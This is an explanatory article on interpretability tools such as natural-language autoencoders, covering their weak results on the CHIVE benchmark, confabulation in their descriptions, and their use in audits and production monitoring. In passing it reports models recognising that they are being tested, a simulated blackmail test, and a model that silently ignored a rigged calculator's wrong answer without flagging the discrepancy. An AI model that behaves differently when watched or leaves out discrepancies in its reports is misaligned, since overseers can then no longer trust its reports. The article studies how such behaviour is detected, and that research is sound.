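The study tested activation oracles, sparse autoencoders (SAEs) and natural-language autoencoders (NLAs). An NLA consists of two language models. The first, the verbaliser, turns an activation vector h into a written description z. The second, the reconstructor, tries to recover the vector from the description alone. Training reduces the average error

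‖h − ĥ(z)‖²

where ĥ(z) is the reconstructed vector. A description counts as good if it helps the reconstructor, so nobody has to label activations by hand. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues first trained both parts on summaries written by Claude, because an untrained verbaliser produced nonsense. Their finished NLAs explained 60 to 80% of the variance in the activations, up from 30 to 40% after this first stage.

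They also tested whether the descriptions capture anything that affects a model's output. Claude Opus 4.6 had to complete a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". At the end of that line, before the model had written its rhyme, the NLA's description mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed the rabbit to a mouse in the description, reconstructed activations from both versions, and shifted the model's own activations in the direction of the difference between them. The rhyme changed as intended about half the time.

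### No gain over the transcript

The table shows the results for Gemma with three readers. The score is AUC, as in the anaesthesiology study, so 0.5 is what guessing would achieve and 1 means every true claim was ranked above every false one.

| Information available | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript only | 0.814 | 0.819 | 0.793 |
| With activation oracle | 0.810 | 0.810 | 0.784 |
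| With NLA | 0.808 | 0.812 | 0.654 |
| With SAE | 0.812 | 0.809 | 0.746 |

No tool improved any reader's score, and two of them lowered Gemini's considerably. The tools also did not help Opus predict the behaviour of a second model, Qwen3-8B.

Poor settings don't seem to be the reason. The researchers let Opus make between two and ten tool calls per claim and varied how many tokens it could inspect in each call to the NLA or SAE. The estimated changes in AUC ranged from −0.012 to +0.004, and every 95% interval included zero. Rewriting the prompts by hand didn't help, nor did an overnight run in which Claude Fable 5 optimised the prompts and settings for each tool.

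The tools' output changed Opus's yes/no answer in 8 to 16% of cases, depending on the tool and the type of claim, usually towards predicting that the edit would have no effect. With the NLA, Opus's accuracy fell from 73% to 63% on true claims and rose from 74% to 81% on false ones, a net loss of about two points. AUC depends only on how Opus ranks the claims, so lowering every probability by the same amount would leave it unchanged. The NLA mostly made Opus more reluctant to predict a change, without helping it identify which edits would have an effect.

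### Descriptions that mention the cause but not the connection

The tools' outputs usually mentioned both the feature that an edit would change and the behaviour, but almost never connected them. A judge reviewed the NLA descriptions that Opus had requested for 479 true claims and found only three claims (0.6%) for which a description stated that the feature caused the behaviour. Searching the descriptions of every token in the transcripts raised the share to 1.2%.

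Weaker hints were more common, appearing for 47% of true claims and 30% of false ones. They were somewhat informative on their own, with an AUC of 0.60, but the transcript alone gave 0.77 on the same claims. Adding the hints to the transcript-based predictions raised AUC by only 0.001, so they mostly repeated what Opus could already work out from the transcript.

In one case, a user asked what goals streamers set on the video site Twitch, without naming a channel. Gemma requested data for the channel "xqc", a name it had copied from the default setting of an unrelated tool. The NLA's descriptions referred to famous streamers, and xqc is one, so Opus lowered its estimate that changing the default would affect the request from 56% to 32%. In fact, changing the default stopped Gemma from requesting xqc.

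The NLA was more helpful when Gemma recommended MiniLM, a model that can't generate text, for building a chatbot. The proposed edit added a requirement that the chatbot reply in natural language. None of the descriptions suggested that Gemma was representing MiniLM's limitation, so Opus lowered its probability of a change from 50% to 25%. After the edit, Gemma still recommended a model of the same unsuitable type.

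### How much room there was to improve

Some effects may be impossible to predict without running the edit, so nobody knows the highest score a reader could achieve. The researchers also trained models to predict how edits would change their own behaviour. Qwen3-8B, trained on about 37,000 claims, and a much larger Qwen model, trained on about 40,000, both came within 0.03 AUC of Opus given the transcript, but neither clearly beat it.

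To test whether a model has an advantage in predicting itself, the researchers trained Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B on identical data about Qwen, then repeated the experiment with data about Llama. In both cases, the other model predicted the target model's behaviour as well as the target did. The score from the transcript may be close to the highest achievable, or all these methods may miss the same useful information.

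### Facts that are missing from the transcript

Tools have often helped explain planted behaviours by revealing something that is not in the prompt, such as a secret word. In CHIVE, the cause is a feature of the prompt, so the reader can already see it. A tool that adds nothing in CHIVE may still help when the transcript omits the relevant fact.

One such fact is whether a model recognises that it is being tested. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that NLA descriptions indicated this recognition on 26% of problems from a public coding benchmark and in less than 1% of ordinary user conversations. There is no direct way to check these figures, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues rewrote test prompts to look more realistic, which should make a model less suspicious. The measured rate fell or stayed the same on all eleven tests, though some differences were within the noise.

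That is evidence that the measure responds to suspicion, but the percentages depend on the counting rule. The researchers sampled 50 tokens from each transcript and flagged the transcript if even one description indicated awareness of a test. If one description in a thousand indicated this wrongly, the rule would flag about 5% of transcripts by mistake (1 − 0.999⁵⁰). The NLA measure can also miss real cases, since on a simulated blackmail test it was lower than the rate at which the model openly mentioned being tested.

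### Suggesting causes that nobody had considered

A tool might also suggest a hypothesis that researchers can check by other means. Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. NLA descriptions referred to the other language well before the model switched to it. This led Fraser-Taliente and colleagues to suspect faulty training data, and they found examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the response in the original language. CHIVE tests only causes in the prompt, so its score for the NLA couldn't have reflected this finding.

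*Would this change your answer?* questions how much the NLA contributed in such cases. The researchers described four behaviours from the NLA paper to two older Claude models, without mentioning the causes, and asked for five guesses at the cause of each. For every behaviour and model, the cause found with the NLA was among the first three guesses in at least six of ten attempts. The researchers expect that a leading model can nearly always suggest a roughly correct cause within 10 to 100 guesses. If so, they argue, it is important to get better at telling which guess is correct.

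The test probably understates the NLA's contribution. The researchers knew the causes when they wrote the descriptions, which could have influenced the details they included. An investigator with a list of guesses also wouldn't know which one to check first. For the language switching, the right cause was Opus 4.5's first guess in only three of ten attempts.

### Separate judges for usefulness, support and writing

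Descriptions can also contain invented details, a problem that researchers call confabulation. Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, scored NLA descriptions with three separate judges, all of them language models:

- **Usefulness:** the judge sees only the description and answers questions about the original text or what comes next.
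- **Support in the source:** the judge compares each claim in the description with the text that the explained model had read.
- **Writing quality:** the judge sees only the description and counts unclear, contradictory or repetitive passages.

One source text gave a singer's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell. The description gave three other names, including Kristopher Ellis and Tracy Ellzell. These were wrong and contradicted each other, but a reader could still learn from the description that the text was about someone's real name. A single quality score would not separate the errors from the useful information.

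Lek and colleagues compared each description with the description of a very similar text to check that it conveyed more than the general topic. Suppose one text reads "Alice lent Bob a book" and the other reverses the names. A description that mentions only that someone lent a book doesn't help the judge answer who lent it. This measure of specific information rose during training on all three models they studied, but unsupported claims and writing defects also increased as reconstruction improved.

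The NLA that Anthropic released for Gemma-3-27B, which the CHIVE study used, shows the same combination. The judge answered 85.7% of the classification questions correctly from its descriptions, but the original text didn't support 76.3% of the claims in them. The judge didn't have that text, while CHIVE's reader did, so a description can score well for usefulness and still add nothing for a reader who has the transcript.

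A claim that the text doesn't support may still be true of the model. For example, a description might correctly report that a model plans to end a line with "rabbit" when the preceding text doesn't mention one. The support judge would penalise that claim, even though it reveals the kind of hidden information that makes an NLA valuable. Because the judge's score measures faithfulness to the text, checking faithfulness to the model needs a different test.

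### A different reward for descriptions

NLA training rewards any wording that helps rebuild an activation, whether or not it is true. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training, but Lek and colleagues saw it rise. The two teams used different models and judges, which may explain the disagreement.

Lek and colleagues also found that the usual reward gives no credit for some useful information. Suppose an activation is equally likely to point up, down, left or right. A description that narrows this to left or right doesn't improve the reconstructor's best single guess, because the average of those two directions is still zero. Their alternative, Flow-NLA, gives the reconstructor a noisy copy of the activation and rewards descriptions that help it remove the noise. If the noisy copy could have come from either "up" or "right", the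 same description shows that it came from "right".

The table compares ordinary training with Flow-NLA, in that order in each cell.

| Explained model | Classification questions answered correctly | Claims without support | Writing defects per description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 79.7% / 80.3% | 83.7% / 71.9% | 1.63 / 0.99 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 84.2% / 83.8% | 77.8% / 60.8% | 1.38 / 0.89 |
| Apertus-v1.5-8B | 77.5% / 78.4% | 81.3% / 72.8% | 1.50 / 0.75 |

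Flow-NLA kept the descriptions about as useful on these questions while reducing the other problems, but most claims still lacked support. The new reward doesn't measure whether the text supports the claims either, so it isn't clear why it reduces confabulation. Lek and colleagues acknowledge that other differences in how they ran the two methods may have contributed.

### Use in audits and monitoring

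Anthropic's researchers look for themes that recur across tokens, which are more often accurate than specific details, and they confirm important findings with other methods. While auditing Opus 4.6, they gave it an arithmetic problem whose answer was 491 and a calculator rigged to return 492. The model reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy. NLA descriptions suggested that the model had worked out the answer before calling the calculator, and a separate analysis of its internal features supported this.

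In May 2026, NLAs took so much computation that they were used mainly for investigations of this kind. An NLA writes about 500 tokens for each activation, so describing every token was impractical for transcripts longer than about 10,000 tokens. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that by December, text-producing tools had become the basis for monitors that Anthropic runs in production. The team wants tools that read activations because newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, which leaves less for an ordinary monitor to check. It doesn't yet consider the text-producing tools reliable enough to be the main defence.

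Monitoring requires a different test from CHIVE's, because a monitor has to pick out rare problems among many ordinary conversations. If it wrongly flagged 1% of a million conversations, someone would have to review 10,000 false alarms. To compare monitors, researchers would need to run each one on the same traffic and measure how many real problems it catches at a given false-alarm rate.
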